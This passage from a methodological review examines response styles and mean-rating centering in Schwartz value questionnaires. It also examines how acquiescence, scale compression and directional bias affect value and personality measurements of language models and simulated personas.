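A defender of centering could reply that the same habit may affect both sets of answers. Two of the well-being items are statements that people agree or disagree with, so a respondent who agrees with everything will score high on both well-being and the value ratings. The religion question allows a rough check, because people rated their religiousness from "not at all" to "very", much as they rated their sense of direction in life from "not at all" to "completely". A general pull toward the high end should affect both answers about equally, but the mean rating correlates at .11 with religiousness and .22 with sense of direction. Scale use therefore probably doesn't explain the whole relationship with well-being. Self-presentation still might, since most people would prefer to appear to have direction in life.

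In 2000, Sagiv and Schwartz studied values and well-being after statistically removing the mean rating. According to Borg and Bardi, the resulting correlations with life satisfaction and with positive and negative feelings were slightly lower than even the centered ones in the European data. These low correlations are compatible with two views of the mean rating. It may be a habit, in which case the low correlations are accurate and the higher raw ones are inflated, or it may be partly conviction, in which case the correction removed much of what Sagiv and Schwartz were trying to measure.

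Centering can also strengthen a correlation. Tradition correlates with good health at −.10 in raw scores and −.22 in centered ones. Borg and Bardi note a similar contrast in Parks-Leduc and colleagues' meta-analysis of 60 studies, where power correlated with the trait agreeableness at −.57 in studies that centered and −.25 in studies that didn't. Because correlations can differ this much, readers need to know which score each study used before they compare results. The differences follow largely from the arithmetic in the previous section, so they are not evidence that either score is better.

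### Evidence that habit matters

The strongest support for correcting ratings comes from outside value research. Borg and Bardi cite a 2010 study by Rammstedt, Goldberg and Borg of the Big Five, the standard five-trait model of personality. Among people with little formal education, the five traits did not appear in raw ratings but appeared "with textbook-like clarity" once the ratings were corrected for each person's mean. This result may not carry over to values, because personality questionnaires usually contain items keyed in both directions, and a high average over all of them can hardly reflect stronger traits. Value items all point the same way, so a high average could mean that someone cares more about values in general.

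He and colleagues describe a case in which behavior served as the check. Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen found in 2004 that people in Southern Europe acquiesced more in surveys than people in Western Europe. The southern samples also expressed more liking for products and a stronger intention to buy them, but the researchers found no matching difference in actual purchases. Here the higher ratings were a habit. I know of no comparable test for value ratings would be the natural complaint, and it

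 applies to Borg and Bardi's results as well, since they compared people's ratings with other things the same people said about themselves.

For values, the evidence on social desirability is mixed. In *Value priorities and social desirability*, Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues (1997) gave 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students a value survey and the Marlowe-Crowne scale, a standard measure of the tendency to present oneself favorably. If this tendency merely distorted ratings, high scorers should rate values in general as more important and copy the priorities of those around them. If it was related to what people care about, they should favor values that promote harmony, such as conformity and benevolence, over values that disturb it, such as hedonism and power. Both samples supported the second prediction. The researchers found weak evidence that high scorers rate all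 values higher and no evidence that they copy others' priorities.

Schwartz later cited these samples as showing no link between self-presentation and general importance, which is a little stronger than "weak evidence". Still, the study suggests that most self-presentation shows up in the differences between values, so centering removes little of it and cannot correct for it.

He and colleagues found the same limit across countries. They took SVS data collected from 73 countries between 1988 and 2010 and scored seven country-level value dimensions with and without centering on the country's mean. They estimated each country's acquiescence from the share of "agree" answers in several unrelated international surveys, and its socially desirable responding from published Marlowe-Crowne scores. Before centering, acquiescence correlated positively with all seven dimensions, including ones that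 should conflict. Centering reduced the average variance that acquiescence shared with the dimensions from 18.9% to 10.5%, and reduced its correlation with egalitarianism from .64 to .04.

The variance shared with socially desirable responding rose from 10.0% to 13.9%. (The correlations in their table give about 8% and 12%, a similar rise.) Centering thus removed a good part of one response style but none of the other. The data are country averages, so they don't show that centering works equally well for individuals. Poorer countries also scored higher on both styles, and most of the correlations between styles and cultural values disappeared once He and colleagues controlled for level of development. Removing response style from a comparison of countries may therefore also remove real differences between rich and poor societies.

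### Evidence against routine correction

Fischer (2004), in *Standardization to Account for Cross-Cultural Response Bias*, reviewed how researchers corrected ratings in one leading journal between 1970 and 2002. He sorted the methods by whether they used means, standard deviations or both, and by whether these came from the individual, the group or the culture. Corrections became more common in the 1990s, and researchers mostly made them before comparing group averages or running a factor analysis. He concluded that results based on corrected data are "ambiguous", because the corrected scores have different statistical properties from the originals.

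He and Van de Vijver (2015), in *Self-presentation styles in self-reports*, go further and advise against correcting for response style. They followed a representative Dutch sample over five years and measured values three times with the Rokeach Value Survey, an older list of values. Each time, they extracted one general factor from the value ratings, another from a personality questionnaire and a third from several response styles. All three reflected a common factor, which they interpret as a person's style of self-presentation. Its effect on the relationships between other variables was small and stable.

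On this view, the mean rating partly reflects response style, but that style is a characteristic of the person, like a manner of speaking. This is a reason to study it, and because its effects are small, correcting for it gains little. The finding bears only indirectly on Schwartz's procedure, because the response-style factor combined extreme, midpoint and socially desirable responding but left out acquiescence, the style that centering is best suited to remove.

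Rudnev simulated value ratings so that he could measure each method's error against known true scores. In the published version (2021), he reports that centering gave more accurate scores when the data contained a common factor, except when the values were consistently and positively correlated. In an earlier version, he also reports that uncentered scores were biased when the common factor varied a lot between people compared with the individual values, and when the values were negatively correlated. He concludes that no general advice is possible and that researchers need an explicit theory of the common factor in their own setting.

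This advice is hard to follow because the correlations a researcher observes already include the effect of the common factor. In Borg and Bardi's samples, the raw scores correlate positively on average, but acquiescence and a real tendency to care about everything would each produce that. A researcher who accepts Schwartz's claim that opposite values conflict has a reason to center, while one who suspects that caring about one thing goes with caring about others has a reason not to.

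### When the mean rating moves within an hour

All these studies compare different people, whereas steering experiments compare the same respondent before and after an intervention. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) used that before-and-after design to test whether a short conversation with a language model changes people's value priorities. Each of the 200 US participants read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. After writing advice on each dilemma, they rated 19 PVQ-RR items, one for each value, with different items each time. Before writing their second piece of advice, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

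The main outcome was personal focus, which is the average of openness to change and self-enhancement (achievement and power) minus the average of conservation and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). After the conversations, personal focus rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points compared with the control group, but the difference had nearly vanished by the third dilemma. Centering doesn't affect this result because personal focus is a difference between scores.

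Centering affects the four separate scores. Among participants who talked to a chatbot, centered self-enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group, and centered self-transcendence fell. Raw self-transcendence fell by only 0.01 to 0.20, while the mean rating rose by 0.07 to 0.26. Rahman and colleagues conclude that participants did not report a comparable decline in concern for others, although the centered scores alone could suggest that they did.

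That is right about what participants reported, but whether their concern for others declined depends on why their mean rating rose. Rahman and colleagues justify centering with Schwartz's argument that the mean reflects how people use the response scale. If the rise came only from a change in scale use, participants whose raw self-transcendence scores stayed level had come to care slightly less about others, and the centered score was correct. If participants really did come to care more about other values, their concern for others was as strong as before but had become a lower priority relative to those values.

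Part of the rise probably came from self-enhancement. Three of the 19 items measure it, so if no other ratings had changed, a centered gain of 0.56 would have raised the mean rating by about 0.1. For the mean to rise by 0.26, other ratings would also have had to go up. In either case, the mean rating changed within a session that typically lasted half an hour, so it cannot reflect only a fixed habit or only a lasting trait of character.

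Twelve of the 200 participants in the experiment had four centered scores of exactly zero on at least one occasion, most likely because they gave every item the same rating. Rahman and colleagues excluded them from the analysis of the direction of people's priorities, because a flat profile has no direction. They also found that, by the third dilemma, participants who had talked with a model differed less from one another than the control group did. To check whether scale use could explain this, they repeated the analysis with raw scores and with mean ratings alone. The effect remained in the raw scores but was absent in the mean ratings.

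### From people to language models

The arithmetic applies to any respondent, so a steering study can report its results as Rahman and colleagues do. The interpretation of the mean rating is harder to apply to models. Schwartz's premise that no one has more values than anyone else is about people, and the link between high ratings and a sense of direction comes from people describing their own lives. If a model rates all values highly and also claims a strong sense of direction, both answers may come from the same tendency to choose high numbers.

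Human studies also rely on differences between many respondents. A single model without a persona gives researchers only repeated runs, and differences between those runs mostly show how consistent its answers are. Correlations across persona prompts are not evidence that the model's own mean rating reflects a response habit. Researchers would need to check Rudnev's conditions for centering again for each set of personas.

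Researchers can test models directly for directional response bias, which is hard to do with people because they remember their earlier answers. A researcher can ask the same model the same question in fresh conversations, with the scale reversed or with a reverse-keyed version of the item. If the model still gives high numbers after these changes, at least part of its mean rating is a directional response bias. If its ratings reverse to match the new scale or wording, that bias is a poor explanation of the mean rating, and subtracting the mean may remove a consistent pattern in the model's answers.

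## Questionnaires answered by models without a persona

A model that rates every value highly may simply be agreeing with whatever it reads, which is called acquiescence. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias in models, treats acquiescence as an established problem with agree/disagree questions, so it also collects open-ended answers. If acquiescence accounts for most of a model's mean rating, subtracting the mean is the obvious correction. Several teams have reworded or reversed questions to test for acquiescence in models that answer without a persona prompt.

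### Do models simply agree?

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave nine models pairs of opinion questions. In 176 of the pairs, the first version offered two options, such as whether the United States had become more united or more divided, and the second asked "wouldn't you agree" that it was more united. People tend to shift toward agreement when asked the second version. The models showed no consistent human-like pattern across this and four other survey biases. Random typos, which don't affect people's answers, significantly changed the answers of all nine models. Models trained on human feedback reacted less to leading wording than their base models, but more to typos. When a model's rating changes after a rewording, the cause may therefore be general instability rather than a tendency to agree.

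Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, thought "wouldn't you agree" was too ambiguous to test for acquiescence, since either "yes" or "no" can mean agreement. He ran a larger test on five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, with nine tasks in English, German and Polish and about 38,000 question variations. A neutral prompt might ask whether a contract clause is valid or void. Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

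In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent option in the neutral version. With the "disagree" wording, where "no" means that the clause is valid, four of the five again gave more "no" answers than that count from the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models are biased toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

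How to interpret the "disagree" result depends on what one compares it with. In the neutral version, GPT-4o chose the positive option 2,129 times and the negative one 1,265 times. If it were consistent, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,129 times. It did so 1,476 times, which is more than 1,265 but well below 2,129. One can also compare the "agree" and "disagree" versions directly. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of them, so "yes" answers should average 50% across the two.

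| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. In the English counts, all five models accepted the positive judgment less often under every rewording than in the neutral version. That looks more like a tendency not to endorse statements than a preference for one word. All the texts were legal texts, and the tasks were classifications, such as whether a clause is void or a sentence is a definition. None asked how important something is, so the results don't show which way a model would lean on a value questionnaire.

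Later work suggests that models differ in whether they lean toward "yes" or "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether an action was wise, then reversed the question in three ways, for instance by asking whether the action was a mistake. Seven models kept their stance under all three reversals. Five of these seven answered "yes" to 19–36% of the questions about wisdom and to 75–90% of the questions about whether the action was unwise or a mistake, as a cautious respondent should. Four other models, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, changed their stance under all three reversals, so their apparent caution was only a preference for one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found some models strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no".

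### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reversed questions to estimate how much of a model's answer comes from each source. Their method needs a questionnaire that mixes forward items, such as "I worry about things" in a test of neuroticism, with reverse-keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool". Let T be the respondent's trait, B their directional response bias and m the midpoint of the scale. Apart from random error, the average answers are:

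forward mean: F = T + B

reverse mean: R = (2m − T) + B

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them the same way. Subtracting the second line from the first removes B, and adding the lines removes T:

T = m + (F − R)/2

B = (F + R)/2 − m

When the average answers to the forward and reversed items are measured from the scale's midpoint, half their difference gives the trait and half their sum gives the bias. On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, a respondent who averages 4.5 on the forward items and 2.5 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4, one point above the midpoint, and a bias of +0.5. A respondent who answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1.

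The same reasoning applies to differences between respondents. If people differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the two correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. Assuming that trait and bias are independent, the covariance of F and R is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. When the items are numerous enough for random error to be negligible, the correlation ρ between the two means also gives the share of the variation that is due to bias:

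bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, 0 means that trait and bias contribute equally to their differences, and +1 means that they differ only in bias.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary, and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. The researchers asked each item in a new conversation. Across the five personality traits, the correlation between mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items ranged from −.69 to −.82 in people and from +.61 to +.81 in models. Response bias thus accounts for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models.

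Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations were lower but still clearly positive, from +.55 to +.74. Some of the other models leaned toward the high end of the scale and some toward the low end. Acquiescence would have pushed them all upward, so Meyer and colleagues reject it as the general explanation. Each model's bias was also stable, at least among questionnaires of a similar type, which rules out random noise.

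These shares describe differences between models, not how biased any one model is. If developers had trained all 56 models to have the same personality, their traits would vary little, and even a small bias would account for most of the differences between them. But the models' estimated traits cluster near the midpoint of the scale on all five dimensions, as they would for a respondent who ignored the items' content. This makes a strong shared personality a less likely explanation.

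More capable models showed less bias. Among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), bias fell only slightly with size, and none of the five correlations was statistically significant. Over all the personality and risk instruments with enough items of both kinds, the average size of the bias was 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open-weight models. It was 0.09 for the average person, but that is a hard standard to meet because opposite biases cancel when many people's answers are averaged. Compared with individuals, the proprietary models matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and showed roughly twice as much bias on openness and extraversion. The researchers queried the proprietary models in April and May 2026, so the figures may overstate the bias of newer models.

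Misreading could also explain the results. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for human survey respondents, found that every model separates forward from reversed wording less sharply than people do. In several models, nearly all the excess agreement came from the reversed items, which fits a failure to process reversed wording better than a general habit of agreeing. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a companion audit, measures acquiescence by averaging the answers to forward and reversed items before reverse-scoring, which amounts to the half-sum above.

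The half-sum does not separate misreading from bias. Suppose a model has the highest possible trait score, 5, and answers every forward item correctly but misreads half of the reversed items as forward ones. Its forward mean is 5 and its reverse mean is 3, so the formulas give it a trait of 4 and a bias of +1, although it has no preference for high numbers.

However, misreading alone probably doesn't explain the positive correlations. If every model misreads the same share q of the reversed items, the covariance between forward and reverse means is (2q − 1) times the variance of the trait, which is positive only if the models misread more than half of those items. Meyer and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the reversed items that contain a negation, which are the most likely to cause confusion, and the correlations changed by no more than 0.08.

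### High consistency without a trait

Researchers often defend a questionnaire on the grounds that its items correlate with one another. Meyer and colleagues tested this defense on 29 instruments: the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk-taking, some of which were choices between gambles. For each instrument, they compared the share of reverse-keyed items with the average correlation between items, after flipping the reversed answers as usual.

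In models, the two correlated at −.95, compared with only −.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between models' answers to different items was .61, and alpha, the usual index of reliability, reached .85 to .96. These values would normally count as excellent. On balanced instruments, where half the items are reversed, the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −.52. If a model tends to choose high numbers, its answers are consistent when all the items point the same way but contradictory when half are reversed. People's answers remained consistent on balanced instruments.

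The pattern held in all ten ways of prompting the researchers tried, with correlations between −.83 and −.95. Neither showing the model its earlier answers nor reading the probabilities behind a reply instead of its text made much difference.

### What this means for value questionnaires

Meyer and colleagues studied personality and risk, and say that other domains remain to be tested. Their method doesn't work on Schwartz's questionnaires as they stand, because these have no reverse-keyed items. Researchers can calculate F but not R, so they can't separate real importance from bias in a model's mean rating.

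Reversed portraits would supply the missing equation. Ana and Ben, the invented respondents from the section on centering, both have a mean rating of 4, but Ben's true average is 3 and he adds a point to every rating. On a six-point scale, portraits of people who do not care about each value would get an average of 3 from Ana (7 − 4) and 5 from Ben (7 − 3 + 1). Half the sum of each respondent's two averages, minus the scale's midpoint of 3.5, gives a bias of 0 for Ana and +1 for Ben.

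Without such items, a model's priorities can be measured more reliably than its overall level of concern, since centering removes any bias that is the same for every portrait. But the bias may differ between items. For example, a model might answer clearly about caring for nature but default to its most frequent number for portraits about tradition. Centering would then remove only the average bias and leave the rest in the scores for particular values.

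The consistency result also weakens a common argument for trusting a model's value scores. If value questionnaires behave like the other one-directional instruments, with an average correlation of .61 between items, two items measuring the same value would have an alpha of about .76. The average alpha for people on the 21-item version is .57. The models would therefore look more reliable than people, possibly only because they tend to choose certain numbers.

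Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the existing items, a remedy that takes less work than writing new ones. "Very much like me" would be 6 on half of the portraits and 1 on the other half. Reversing the scale on every item doesn't help, because the bias still affects all of them in the same way. Nobody had tested this method when they proposed it. It should detect a model's tendency to pick a particular number or position on the list, but it would miss a tendency to pick the words "like me", which only reversed portraits could detect.

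### Seventeen models and the circle of values

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much centering can repair. The study gave 17 models the PVQ-40 and other inventories, then correlated the ten Schwartz values with one another, treating each model as a respondent. Nearly all the correlations were positive. This doesn't fit Schwartz's circle, but it is what happens when some models rate everything higher than others do.

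The published scores show how different the models' ratings were. The table gives three sets of these scores, converted back to the six-point scale and centered, on the assumption that the models answered all 40 items.

| Model | Mean rating | Benevolence, raw | Power, raw | Benevolence, centered | Power, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.75 | 5.25 | 1.00 | +1.50 | −2.75 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 5.05 | 5.00 | 4.33 | −0.05 | −0.72 |
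| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 4.90 | 5.00 | 5.00 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The three models rate benevolence almost equally, but only GPT-4 Turbo clearly ranks it above power. Qwen1.5-1.8B and Mistral-7B v0.1 each averaged 5 on nine of the ten values, which is close to the flat profiles that researchers discard in human data. Two other models gave almost no usable answers to the PVQ-40.

Ye and colleagues centered the scores and recalculated the correlations, but the results still didn't match the theory. A constant shift therefore cannot be the whole problem, because centering would have removed it and the circle should have appeared. Differences in spread may also contribute. In the table, the gap between benevolence and power is 4.25 points in one model and zero in another, and centering does not remove such differences.

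Scale use may also explain less of the failure than it seems to. With about 15 usable models, a correlation has to be larger than roughly .5 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, and six of the 17 models were versions of Qwen1.5, so those six are hardly independent respondents. The circle is also a pattern in how people differ from one another. If developers have trained their models toward much the same values, the remaining differences between models are mostly noise, and no circle would appear even if each model's own priorities were real.

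Ye and colleagues proposed measuring values from free text instead. The model answers open questions, often dilemmas in which two values conflict. GPT-3.5 Turbo breaks the answers into short statements of opinion, and a version of Llama 3 that the researchers trained for the purpose judges whether each statement supports or opposes a given value. The model's score is the average of these judgments. These scores fit the theory better. The researchers acknowledge that their judge learned in training how values relate to one another, so part of the circle may come from the judge rather than from the models it scored.

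They also compared how well each method predicts safety. They used a linear classifier to predict, from the value scores of two models, which one had done better on a safety benchmark, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the value scores | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 56.7% |
| Questionnaire items reworded as requests for advice | 67.8% |
| Free text | 85.6% |

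The gap is large, but the comparison favors free text because the models' texts were answers to prompts from the same safety benchmark, so the predictor and the outcome overlap. The 85.6% also comes from a different set of values, based on the work of the culture researcher Geert Hofstede. With Schwartz's values alone, predictions from free text were right 73% of the time, still at least 16 points above the questionnaires' best result with any set of values (56.7%). These estimates are rough because each test involved only four models and accuracy varied widely across random splits of the models (a standard deviation of 26 points for the questionnaires).

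Lack of centering doesn't explain the questionnaires' poor results. By weighting raw scores against each other, a linear classifier can reproduce any comparison between values that centered scores contain. With only nine models as training data, the classifier may not have found the best weights, but the raw scores did contain the information.

### Middling answers and measured alignment

Many studies compare models' answers with those of different human groups, and scale use affects this comparison too. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 US census questions to 43 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. All the models tended to favor or avoid the option labeled "A", and small models favored it strongly. After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were spread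 almost evenly across them. Models trained to follow instructions varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even spread than to those of the US population. The models therefore seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. A model that spread its answers evenly across a six-point value scale would average 3.5 on every item and have no measurable priorities.

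Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, looked for a similar effect in recent models. They compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey on 47 questions, including the 21 value items. They asked each question 20 times and used each model's most common answer. For each question, the alignment between a person and a model is:

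alignment = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of answer options)

On average across the questions that all ten models answered, the models were closer to people with more education and higher incomes, and closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians.

This measure depends on how strongly people answer as well as on what they think. To isolate the effect, Wightman and colleagues invented a model that always picks the midpoint of the scale. It has no opinions, so if it appears closer to one group than to another, the only reason can be that the first group's answers lie nearer the middle. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone who answers 4 has an alignment of 0.91 with this model. People who answer 0 and people who answer 10 both have an alignment of 0.55, although they disagree completely with each other.

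Social groups differed in their alignment with the invented model. Wightman and colleagues concluded that these differences don't account for their main findings, though they may contribute to the results for some groups. The effect matters most for models that often choose middle answers. For Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6, alignment was clearly lower among respondents who gave more extreme answers. Elsewhere, Wightman and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.7 as also leaning toward the middle.

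These three models have the highest overall alignment of the ten, between 0.70 and 0.75, while the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models score between 0.58 and 0.61. Part of the three models' lead probably comes from giving cautious, middle answers, which are never far from any respondent's answer. Their answers may also be closer to European opinion.

Centering would not solve this problem, but for the 21 value items researchers could correlate each respondent's ratings with the model's. Correlation ignores how widely the ratings are spread. A model that always chose the middle rating would have no correlation with anyone, because its ratings don't vary, so it would not be mistaken for a close match.

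## Questionnaires answered by models playing a person

A model told to answer as a retired nurse may rate benevolence higher because it associates nurses with caring about others. It may also use the scale differently, for example by rating everything higher to sound warm, avoiding the low end to sound polite, or choosing extreme ratings because it exaggerates the character. Unlike the higher rating for benevolence, these changes don't reflect the priorities the model attributes to the nurse. An instruction to make a good impression could have similar effects on scale use.

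### How scale use distorts comparisons between personas

Suppose the answers that best fit a persona are 5 for benevolence, 2 for power and 4 for each of the other eight values, and all ten count equally toward the mean rating. The table shows the scores when a model gives these answers and when it distorts them in each of four ways.

| How the model answers | Benevolence, raw | Power, raw | Each other value, raw | Mean rating | Benevolence, centered | Power, centered |
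|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.9 | +1.1 | −1.9 |
| Everything one point higher | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4.9 | +1.1 | −1.9 |
| Distances from 3.5 halved | 4.25 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 3.7 | +0.55 | −0.95 |
| Nothing below 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Caricature of a kind person | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3.9 | +2.1 | −2.9 |

If two personas should have exactly the same priorities, but the model answers as intended for one and a point too high on every item for the other, their raw scores differ by a point on every value. Centering removes this false difference, as long as no intended rating was already at the top of the scale.

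Centering does not correct compression. If the model halves the distances for only one persona, that persona seems less kind and more interested in power than the other, in both raw and centered scores. If it halves them for both, personas with the same priorities still look the same, but real differences between personas shrink by half.

Avoiding the low end of the scale also raises the mean rating, but centering can't correct for this because only the low ratings rise. In the table, benevolence keeps its rating of 5, but its centered score falls by 0.1. The caricature gains a full point on benevolence in both raw and centered scores, and we can't tell from its answers whether the model exaggerated or the persona really is that lopsided.

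### Three hundred questionnaires per prompt

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2024), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues gave the 57-item PVQ-RR to six models, all now several generations old: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. Each prompt presented all the items at once and was run 300 times at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is).

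Rozen and colleagues used five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the usual instructions. Three others told the model to answer as someone with a particular title and surname, as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, or as a character the model had described in two or three sentences. The fifth, which the researchers call a value anchor, said "Answer as a person that is" and added a description of one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". They compared the results with the answers of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

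To rank the values, the researchers centered the scores in each run and averaged them over runs. Centering could not have changed the rankings, because the models answered every item in the data sets analyzed.

Rozen and colleagues show the rank correlations with the human order only in a color-coded chart. They describe them as above .8 for many combinations of model and prompt, and as very low for GPT-4 without a persona. For names and value anchors they also print the average scores, so those correlations can be recalculated. At temperature 0, the recalculated correlations run from .75 to .83 with value anchors and from .72 to .91 with names. A surname was therefore enough to produce a fairly human ranking, but that ranking can change with temperature. For Gemini Pro with names, the correlation falls from .84 at temperature 0 to .49 at temperature 0.7, and caring for people close to oneself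 drops from third place to thirteenth.

The second test was whether the values form Schwartz's circle. The researchers correlated the 19 values across the 300 runs, mapped them so that highly correlated values lay close together, and measured the misfit between this map and the human one. The table gives the misfit at temperature 0, where lower is better.

| Model | No persona | Age, gender, job, hobby | Character written by the model | Name | Value anchor |
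|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .92 | .53 | .25 | .32 | .23 |
| Gemini Pro | .87 | .42 | .39 | .71 | .11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .80 | .47 | .58 | .60 | .18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .61 | .29 | .37 | .45 | .10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .42 | .19 | .39 | .23 | .10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | – | – | .31 | .23 | .16 |

Without a persona, the runs either hardly differed or contradicted themselves, so the correlations reflected little except noise. Value anchors gave the best fit for every model at this temperature. According to Rozen and colleagues, this is because an anchor raised the ratings of its own value and neighboring values, and lowered those of values on the opposite side of the circle. Averaged over all the anchors, the ratings roughly follow a sine wave around the circle.

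Each prompt describes only one value, so the models must have learned which values go together. But the researchers also built the circle into their sample by anchoring the prompts on values all around it. Real people don't each organize their values around a single one, so the good fit is better evidence that the models have learned how values relate than that they reproduce a human population.

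The paper describes centering only for the rankings and doesn't specify which scores went into the correlations. Schwartz's manuals recommend raw scores for such maps. The choice could matter because all the raw correlations go up if some personas rate everything higher than others do. In Borg and Bardi's human samples, centered scores also fitted a perfect circle better than raw scores did. The misfit figures therefore can't show how much scale use contributed to the differences between prompts.

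The models may also exaggerate the differences between values. Among people, the averages run from +0.79 for caring to −1.40 for dominance over others, a gap of 2.2 points. At temperature 0, the gap between a model's highest and lowest value was 3.5 to 4.8 points with names and 2.8 to 4.1 with value anchors.

Averaging may explain part of this. People disagree about what matters most, so their highs and lows partly cancel out in the average, while those of 300 similar personas mostly don't. This explanation fits personas given names better than personas given value anchors, which make them disagree by design, so the models probably also exaggerated somewhat.

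### Compressed answers in simulated surveys

In tests published in 2026, the personas' answers were instead too close together, although none of the questionnaires in the two largest comparisons below measured values.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 37 models each answered 68 items about work as if they were each of 100 real Lithuanian employees. The prompt gave the employee's job, age, education and other details but left out the employee's own answers. For the median model, the standard deviation of an item across respondents was 0.55 times the human figure on a work performance questionnaire (the IWPQ) and 0.47 times on a work engagement questionnaire (the UWES). A simulated employee's answers also varied less from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real employee.

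This happened even though the prompt told the models to use the full scale. They chose the end points less often than people did (by 22 percentage points) and the midpoint more often (by 17). The researchers measured acquiescence on the two questionnaires with reverse-keyed items. On average, it was slightly higher in the models than in people, by 0.24 human standard deviations. Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.54 standard deviations below people, and Nova 2 Lite was 1.26 above.

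The descriptions did affect the models' answers. Changing only an employee's role, from ordinary staff to manager or the reverse, moved scores by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real staff and real managers. Changing the gender moved them by 0.06.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's reaction to gender was 0.10 when measured in human standard deviations, but 0.40 when divided by the spread of the model's own shifts, because those shifts varied much less from persona to persona than real people's scores do. A study of value personas that uses only the model's own spread as its unit could similarly make a small change look large.

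In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had gpt-oss-120b answer 14 questions about digital skills as 1,300 Korean personas, and compared the results with answers from 6,245 Korean adults. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"), the adults chose the lowest answer for 21.5% of the computer items and 13.7% of the mobile ones. The personas chose it for 0.2% and 0.3%, respectively.

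Reversing the order of the options barely changed this, so their position on the list was not the cause. More information about each persona's access to and use of technology helped only a little, raising the figures to about 1.3%.

The clearest evidence that the model avoids the lowest answer, "not at all", comes from 25 personas described as not having used the internet in the past month. On the computer items, the model chose the lowest answer for these personas 17% of the time and the second-lowest 75% of the time. The 374 real people who reported not using the internet in the past month gave the lowest answer 78% of the time. If the model did the same on a value questionnaire, it would choose "not like me" instead of "not like me at all" for the values a persona cares least about, which would raise the mean rating.

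Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, suggests that compression arises when a model converts a written answer into a number. When a model rated the text, the errors had a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.87 when ratings were based on the text's similarity to sample answers. The result was nearly the same when a different model had written the text. This is weak evidence for compression because the models' ratings were also correct more often, and a more accurate rater makes smaller errors.

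### Why reliability stays high

A compressed questionnaire can still look excellent by the usual test of reliability. In Song and Hong's data, alpha for the computer items was .944 for the personas and .965 for people, and for the mobile items it was .937 and .938. The formula for k items shows why:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha depends on the ratio of the summed item variances to the variance of the total score, not on the size of either. For the seven computer items, the human alpha implies that this ratio is about 17%. Among the personas, the summed item variances were 45% of their human value, and the variance of the total score was 41% of its human value. The ratio therefore rises only to 19%, and alpha stays near .94 even though both variances fell by more than half.

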